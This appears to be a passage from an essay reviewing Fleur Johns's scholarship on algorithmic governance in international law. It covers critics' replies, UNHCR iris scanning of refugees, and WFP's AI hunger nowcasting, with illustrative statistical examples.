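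In her reply, Alexander asks about the social relations in which people make and use machine learning. She agrees that the scanner takes discretion away from aid workers, and notes that the workers in Johns's account seem relieved because they no longer feel responsible for refusing soap and flour to desperate people. She doubts that control will simply shift to headquarters, because when camps lose electricity or data connections, the scanner stops working and staff must use their own judgement again.

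Alexander adds that refugees also act together, as colonial subjects did. Officials who sorted people into census categories helped to create new national and ethnic identities, but class solidarity often cut across those categories. This precedent gives some support to Johns's hope for co-patterners, although people counted in a census, unlike co-patterners, usually knew how they had been classified.

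Alexander also sees a danger in the IAEA's interest in "citizen sensors", members of the public whose posts and pictures might reveal a hidden site. Someone who puts a photograph online may not know that a UN body will use it, and may be punished at home as a whistleblower. Johns had concentrated on how hard the algorithms are to understand. Alexander's concern is more urgent for the person who took the photograph, and Johns could take it up within her own approach. Johns's later turn to data flows, which in the interview with Du and Johns includes the question of who is entitled to the data, is close to what Alexander asked for.

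In *Sensing Possibility in International Law*, Keith Culver questions whether international law needs a single shared picture of the world. He agrees that automated analysis may make such a picture harder to maintain. But he argues that legal order is more varied and local than lawyers assume, and that people increasingly experience it in regions and large cities such as Greater London and Greater Paris. A region could combine data analysis with direct observation and compare its methods with those of other regions, which is easier than maintaining one picture for the planet.

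This might work for air pollution or housing, but it does not suit Johns's two cases, in which the facts have to convince outsiders. Iran's neighbours and rivals must all be able to believe a finding about Iran, and Amena's claim involved two states and a UN agency. Nuclear inspection did have a regional system, run by the European body EURATOM, but Mallard finds that the IAEA copied EURATOM's accounting method after 1968 along with its loopholes. Culver himself concedes that automated analysis can disrupt regional methods as easily as global ones.

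### Description and critique

Sullivan is the most sympathetic of the five, and he raises the question that divides the others. Lawyers usually criticise a practice by measuring it against a rule or a right. Johns, he writes, describes the practice so closely that its problems become visible. She draws on the international lawyer Anne Orford, who has defended description as a method, and on the anthropologist Annelise Riles, who studied the routine paperwork behind financial markets. Sullivan's main example is nuclear inspection. Under the treaty regime, an expert elite is supposed to do the observing, but inspection increasingly relies on data mining. Johns brings out this contradiction "merely by describing its technicalities".

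One of Mallard's corrections weakens the example. Johns says the treaty gives priority to observation, but Mallard points out that it does not, because East and West disagreed about verification and could not have concluded a treaty that settled the matter. The inspectors' methods come from later agreements, which also provided for instruments. If Mallard is right, the IAEA broke no promise by using software. He treats this as a minor technical point, but Johns's critique works by description and so depends on getting such points right.

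Sullivan thinks Johns's two "snapshots" are too brief to support her claims about global inequality. He would follow the refugees' data further to learn who UNHCR shares it with, whether it is linked to the large national databases of Pakistan and Afghanistan, and how scans of individuals become the population figures that donors want. He also doubts that automation is as new as Johns sometimes suggests. He studies security lists, where officials combine automation with ordinary watchlists, much as in the list-plus-algorithm Johns describes.

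Johns had anticipated some of this. She places her description between a detailed case study and a general theory, and says she writes partly in a speculative mode. In the interview she adds that theory need not capture the world but can be an intervention, "a way of wedging something open", and that its failures can be productive. This is a good defence of a concept such as sensing practice, which has led other people to ask useful questions, but not of the claim that power has moved from one group to another. Testing that factual claim would require knowing, for instance, how often UNHCR staff gave aid to suspected recyclers before the scanner arrived and how often they overruled it afterwards.

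Johns's description also relies on a norm. She holds that inequality in the capacity to make sense of the world is built into international law, but only a reader who cares about equality has reason to mind. Because she leaves this norm in the background, an official at UNHCR could accept her whole account of Takhta Baig and still call the scanner progress, since it treats all applicants alike and leaves no room for bribes or favours to a leader's relatives. Whether refugees lost anything when aid workers lost their discretion depends on how the workers had used it and how much weight equal treatment deserves against mercy, and more detail about the machine would not settle either question.

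Guild states her norms first, and they may not fit the case. She relies on the prohibition of automated decisions in European law, citing a study of Article 15 of the EU's data protection directive. The directive bound European states, not a UN agency in Pakistan, and the article covered only decisions based solely on automated processing. At Takhta Baig, officials spoke to Amena before they refused her, so UNHCR could have said that a human decided. A description like Johns's is needed to show how little the officials had left to decide, but it takes a norm like Guild's to say that UNHCR should have given them the authority to overrule the alarm and kept enough information to tell when it was wrong.

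## From data mining to AI: the argument and the practice since 2018

Johns's newest work on the subject is *Global Governance by Data: Infrastructures of Algorithmic Rule*, a collection of essays she edited with Gavin Sullivan, who had replied to her in 2017, and the international lawyer Dimitri Van Den Meerssche. Cambridge University Press dates the book to July 2026 and makes it free to read. The publisher's description is about AI from its second sentence on. According to the publisher, AI and algorithmic governance are rapidly changing how people know and govern global problems.

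In 2015 Johns asked how the list-plus-algorithm brings "peoples, places and things into lawful relation", and the description uses almost the same phrase about AI. But the claim is now much broader. Johns had three cases in 2014, whereas the new volume extends to labour, the media, supply chains, the environment and war.

The other change is the attention to infrastructure, meaning the databases, sensors, standards and contracts needed before anyone can run an analysis. In the invented border example, officers interviewed passenger F because another traveller's record, at (5,6), had moved a centroid. If that traveller had flown with an airline that does not send its records to the agency, F would not have been interviewed. The outcome depended on an agreement between an airline and a government, which a lawyer who looked only at the algorithm would miss.

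Several chapters take up problems that Johns's earlier work left open. Jake Goldenfein asks who the human is in the "human in the loop", the common requirement that a person take part in an automated decision. At Takhta Baig, a person did take part but had little left to decide. Thao Phan and Scott Wark write on "Race, by proxy", a subject Johns passed over in her 2014 essay, where she treated discrimination mainly as a matter of fixed profiles. Karen Yeung, who co-edited the 2017 handbook, writes about governments that use machine learning to score their citizens.

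The description is more hopeful about the prospects for critique than Johns's early essays. Its phrase about working collectively to "critique and renew" the infrastructures assumes that people can build better ones as well as object to those they have. The contributors need not agree on what better means. Angelina Fisher, Benedict Kingsbury and Thomas Streinz write about Argo, a network of robotic floats that measure the oceans. In *Sensoring the Oceans*, the working-paper version of their chapter, they warn against too much coordination and suggest that letting such infrastructures develop organically may produce useful, unplanned connections. This advice is reasonable for scientific floats but would be bad for a database of refugees or suspects, where an unplanned connection may mean that a new agency starts using the records for a new purpose.

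More scholars were also working in the field when the volume appeared than when Johns published her first essays. In the *European Journal of International Law*, Mignot-Mahdavi (2024) describes international law and technology as a subfield of its own, in which interest in data-driven practices has grown over the past decade.

### From plans to prototypes

Some years earlier, Johns had moved from studying algorithms to studying the habits of the institutions that use them. *From Planning to Prototypes* (Johns 2019) compares BAPPENAS, Indonesia's national planning agency in Jakarta, with Pulse Lab Jakarta, a short walk away, which BAPPENAS and the United Nations set up in 2012 as part of UN Global Pulse. She based the article on interviews and observation from 2015.

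Johns starts from the work of the political scientist James C. Scott, who argued that modern states use maps, censuses and plans to make society "legible", or simple enough to read from the centre. Such tools leave things out, as when a forester's map records the timber in a wood but not the plants that villagers gather there. Johns accepts this criticism but thinks that governments have partly moved on from the practice it describes. They still plan, but they also release prototypes, rough first versions of a policy or tool, and learn from what happens. For example, someone working with prototypes might build a simple price tracker from available data, see who used it and then change it, whereas a planner would survey a district before designing a food programme.

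This extends the claim that data mining governs. Data mining affected which people or places an institution acted on in her earlier cases, and here it also affects how much the institution thinks it must know before it acts.

Global Pulse imagined work of this kind early on, in a scenario prepared for a 2010 meeting. In the scenario, its software detects a sharp rise in food prices, more questions about the cost of fertiliser, and more families cashing in food vouchers. Staff send text messages to radio stations and ask teachers to watch for girls leaving school. The government sends a team to survey households, and the affected communities get more vouchers and school meals. Staff then use the results to retrain the system.

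The scenario also shows how much planning remains. The software only issues a warning. Everything that helps a family comes from a government or aid agency with a budget, a network of schools and a way of surveying households. Other scholars have since made a similar point about the Jakarta lab, whose projects on access to banking added new maps and data searches to a problem that officials had already defined and measured. Johns acknowledges that states continue to plan, so the "from" and "to" in her title suggest too complete a change. Her evidence is enough to show a new style of work, but two offices in one city cannot establish her broader claim that the mainstream of global governance has changed course.

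Her warning to other critics does not depend on that larger claim. She thinks governments and international institutions may have "blunted or outrun" the usual tools of critical lawyers, including appeals to history, context and the grassroots. A planning ministry accused of ignoring local people has to defend its plan. A lab can accept the same criticism, invite some local people to test the next version of its product, and keep control of the money and the data. The critic has then helped to improve the product, but can still ask whether the new version changed who gets what, and whether the people who tested it could have stopped it.

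UNSW's list of publications from Johns's later project on digital humanitarianism includes *Governance by Data*, a 2021 review of research in the field, and *#Help*, a book on how populations, maps and emergencies take shape in digital form. The contrast between governing a population and governing from a flow of data matters to both. Making an estimate from phone records doesn't require a state that can send someone to every door, as a census does, because a phone company may already hold the records. In *#Help* Johns also analyses interfaces, the screens on which officials view this data.

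### A map of hunger

She and four colleagues had tried a similar approach in *Nowcasting for hunger relief* (Wobcke, Compton and colleagues, 2023), a study of a single website, HungerMap LIVE. The UN's World Food Programme (WFP) runs the site, which then covered 90 countries. According to WFP's project overview, it combines data on food, weather, conflict, population and the economy. Where little data is available, it uses AI to supply "nowcasts", estimates of current conditions in places that nobody has recently surveyed, according to WFP's launch announcement.

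Models of this kind predict the share of people who do not eat enough and the share who are coping in drastic ways, such as by skipping meals. Both figures normally come from household surveys. The models learn from existing surveys how the two shares have varied with rainfall, fighting, prices and so on, and use this to estimate them for places and times without surveys.

*Machine learning can guide food security efforts* (2022), a paper in *Nature Food*, presents models of this kind that explained up to 81 per cent of the variation in insufficient food consumption and up to 73 per cent of the variation in drastic coping. On this measure, 0 per cent means a model does no better than giving every region the overall average, and 100 per cent means it is right everywhere.

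An invented example illustrates what 81 per cent means for an official. Suppose the share of people who eat too little varies between regions with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. The model's typical error is then 20 × √0.19, or about 8.7 points. Suppose also that an agency sends help wherever the share is above 40 per cent, and the model puts a province at 38. If the errors follow a bell curve, there is still about a 41 per cent chance that the province's true share is above 40, but an official who sees only the number 38 cannot know this.

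A high score can also hide a more serious weakness, for example when a model just repeats last year's figures for ten regions and one of them has suddenly got much worse.

| | Last year | Model's estimate | True figure now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four regions | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| One region | 10% | 10% | 30% |
| Five regions | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The true figures average 32 per cent. Their squared distances from that average add up to 3,560, and the model's only error, squared, is 400. The model therefore explains 1 − 400/3,560, or 89 per cent, of the variation, but misses the one change an early warning system is meant to catch. Real models use current data on weather and conflict, so they should do better than this, and the *Nature Food* paper includes a method for identifying which variables drive a predicted change. But forecasting tools tend to predict stability more readily than sudden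 decline. A relief agency most needs to know how many past emergencies a model would have flagged, and how early.

Wobcke and colleagues instead asked what people in development expect the site to do and how well it is set up to do it. They combined technical and statistical analysis with interviews and close reading, a method that literary scholars and lawyers use on texts but researchers seldom apply to websites. They examined how the site could guide or mislead its users and proposed additions to make it more usable.

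Close reading can find faults that accuracy scores do not measure. If a map coloured a surveyed province and a predicted one the same shade of red, a user could not tell which figure came from a survey. Using a different colour for predictions might fix this, but a better model would not. Close reading is less suited to showing how far officials rely on the map. A better way to study this would be to compare what they planned to deliver before they saw a nowcast with what they delivered afterwards, especially where the nowcast turned out to be wrong.

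Johns and her colleagues conclude in the study that decision-makers should use machine learning in "history- and context-attentive ways". This is in some tension with her 2019 argument, in which she feared that appeals to history and context, among others, were losing their force. The fairer reading is that she had come to think some improvements worth making even if they don't change who holds power, a position that is easy to defend when the subject is hunger. The study can also be read, less fairly, as just the kind of helpful criticism that a lab can absorb.

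WFP has since rebuilt the site and released the new version on April 16, 2026, according to UN News' *New food alert platform helps humanitarians combat hunger* (2026). The platform draws on more than 300 analysts and on the IPC, the standard international scale for classifying food crises. WFP says it covers more than 50 countries and offers AI-assisted forecasts for 16 "Hunger Hotspots", which are countries that WFP designates. This is very close to what Johns called the list-plus-algorithm in 2014. An official list determines where the forecasts run. If the forecasts then help decide which countries stay on the list, a country left off it will find it harder to get on.

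WFP expects the platform to show, among other things, which countries and regions "require urgent attention". The tool therefore helps determine what officials look at, and this is the strongest reason to call data mining a form of governing.

There is also a strong case for the tool. WFP counts 1.4 million people in the worst category of hunger in 2025, up from 85,000 in 2019, and money for relief is short. It also says that each dollar spent on its early-action programmes saves at least seven dollars. That figure supports early action in general, but it does not show how much of the saving would come from a better map.

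WFP's most worrying figure is the 25 per cent drop in its own "data footprint" in a year as funding fell. Nowcasts can fill the gaps that missing surveys leave, but the models are trained on survey data and would be checked against it. As surveys disappear, officials will have to rely more on predictions that are becoming harder to test. Part of any money saved by forecasting would be well spent on surveying some places that the forecasts rate as safe.

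### Can people in a cluster act together?

Johns hoped that co-patterners, the people who are, as Johns put it in 2014, "co-placed in a pattern", could join together. A village that the map overlooks, for example, might do better if it could join with other overlooked villages. Legal scholars have since given reasons to doubt this hope. The categories of older statistics, such as "unemployed" or "tenant farmer", were public and fairly stable, so people could recognise themselves in them, find one another and make demands. Clusters give people no such lasting label, and often concern what they might do in future.

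European border law suggests that the contrast is somewhat less sharp. The EU's 2018 regulation on ETIAS, a system of advance travel permits for visitors who do not need a visa, provides for an algorithm that compares applications with risk indicators. Officials derive the indicators from patterns in matters such as overstaying and refusals of entry, and revise them as the patterns change, but they still have to write them down. A court or data protection authority with access to the indicators could ask what they were on a given date and whom they affected, though the travellers could not.

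Lawyers who worry about these developments mostly want to restore what the cluster has weakened. They would protect the individual's power to reflect and choose, give a public voice to everyone an infrastructure affects, and remove bias from the data. Viljoen's proposal for democratic control of data is broadly of this kind.

Other legal theorists, who draw on critical Black studies, distrust the remedy. They argue that the free, rational individual whom the law is meant to protect was never a neutral figure, because slavery and colonial rule helped to define that individual by denying the status to others. Being included on those terms may bring little freedom. Their main example is face recognition, which often fails to recognise Black faces. Training a system on more Black faces can correct this, but it also makes it easier for the police to find people who had good reason to stay unseen.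 The Martinican writer Édouard Glissant claimed a "right to opacity", a right not to be made transparent to others. On this view, people sorted by an algorithm can form looser and more experimental associations that the system cannot easily read, without first becoming a recognised group with a list of shared features.

This answers Johns's question unexpectedly, by suggesting that people may be able to act together through ties that the algorithm did not make, and perhaps by spoiling its patterns. The argument is right that accuracy differs from benefit, and anyone who proposes to fix a biased system should have to say who will use the fixed one. It is much weaker on what to do. Its defenders offer a way of thinking about the problem but do not explain how anyone would practise opacity at a border, where refusing to supply data usually means not travelling.

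The harm of being unseen also depends on what a system hands out. A traveller whom the software does not flag walks through, but a hungry village that it misses may get nothing. The shoppers who traded loyalty cards could safely confuse the shop because they risked only losing a discount, while a refugee who refuses an iris scan may risk losing food.

### Complaints against an agency outside national law

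*Doing refugee right(s) with technologies?* explains why refugees have particular difficulty enforcing rights over their data. Places of refuge outside the European Union often serve as testing grounds for new technology. The article argues that this is possible because those involved treat UNHCR's position, and the emergency itself, as "exceptional", and so justify uses of data that the law would otherwise forbid.

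The article argues that several conditions together make refugees' digital rights optional in practice. Refugees already have a precarious legal status, and ideas of privacy tend to assume that the person protected is a citizen. Emergencies favour quick technical solutions. UNHCR negotiates with governments on refugees' behalf and has a special legal position as an international organisation. The harm can last, because data an agency collects now may affect a person's access to rights years later.

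This goes beyond the dispute over Takhta Baig, where even a stronger version of the European rule that Guild cited would not have bound UNHCR. If a government department wrongly refuses someone a benefit, that person can usually go to court, but international organisations generally have immunity from national courts. A woman in Amena's position who believed that the scanner had matched her to the wrong person would therefore depend largely on whatever procedure UNHCR chose to provide. She would be complaining to the body that holds the scan, decides on the aid and speaks for her to the government.

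Abolishing the immunity would be risky because it can also help UNHCR resist a government that demands its files, and some refugees have fled governments that want those files. A safer reform would be to appoint an independent reviewer within the UN system who could examine the scans and order corrections. The states that fund UNHCR could make this a condition of their funding.
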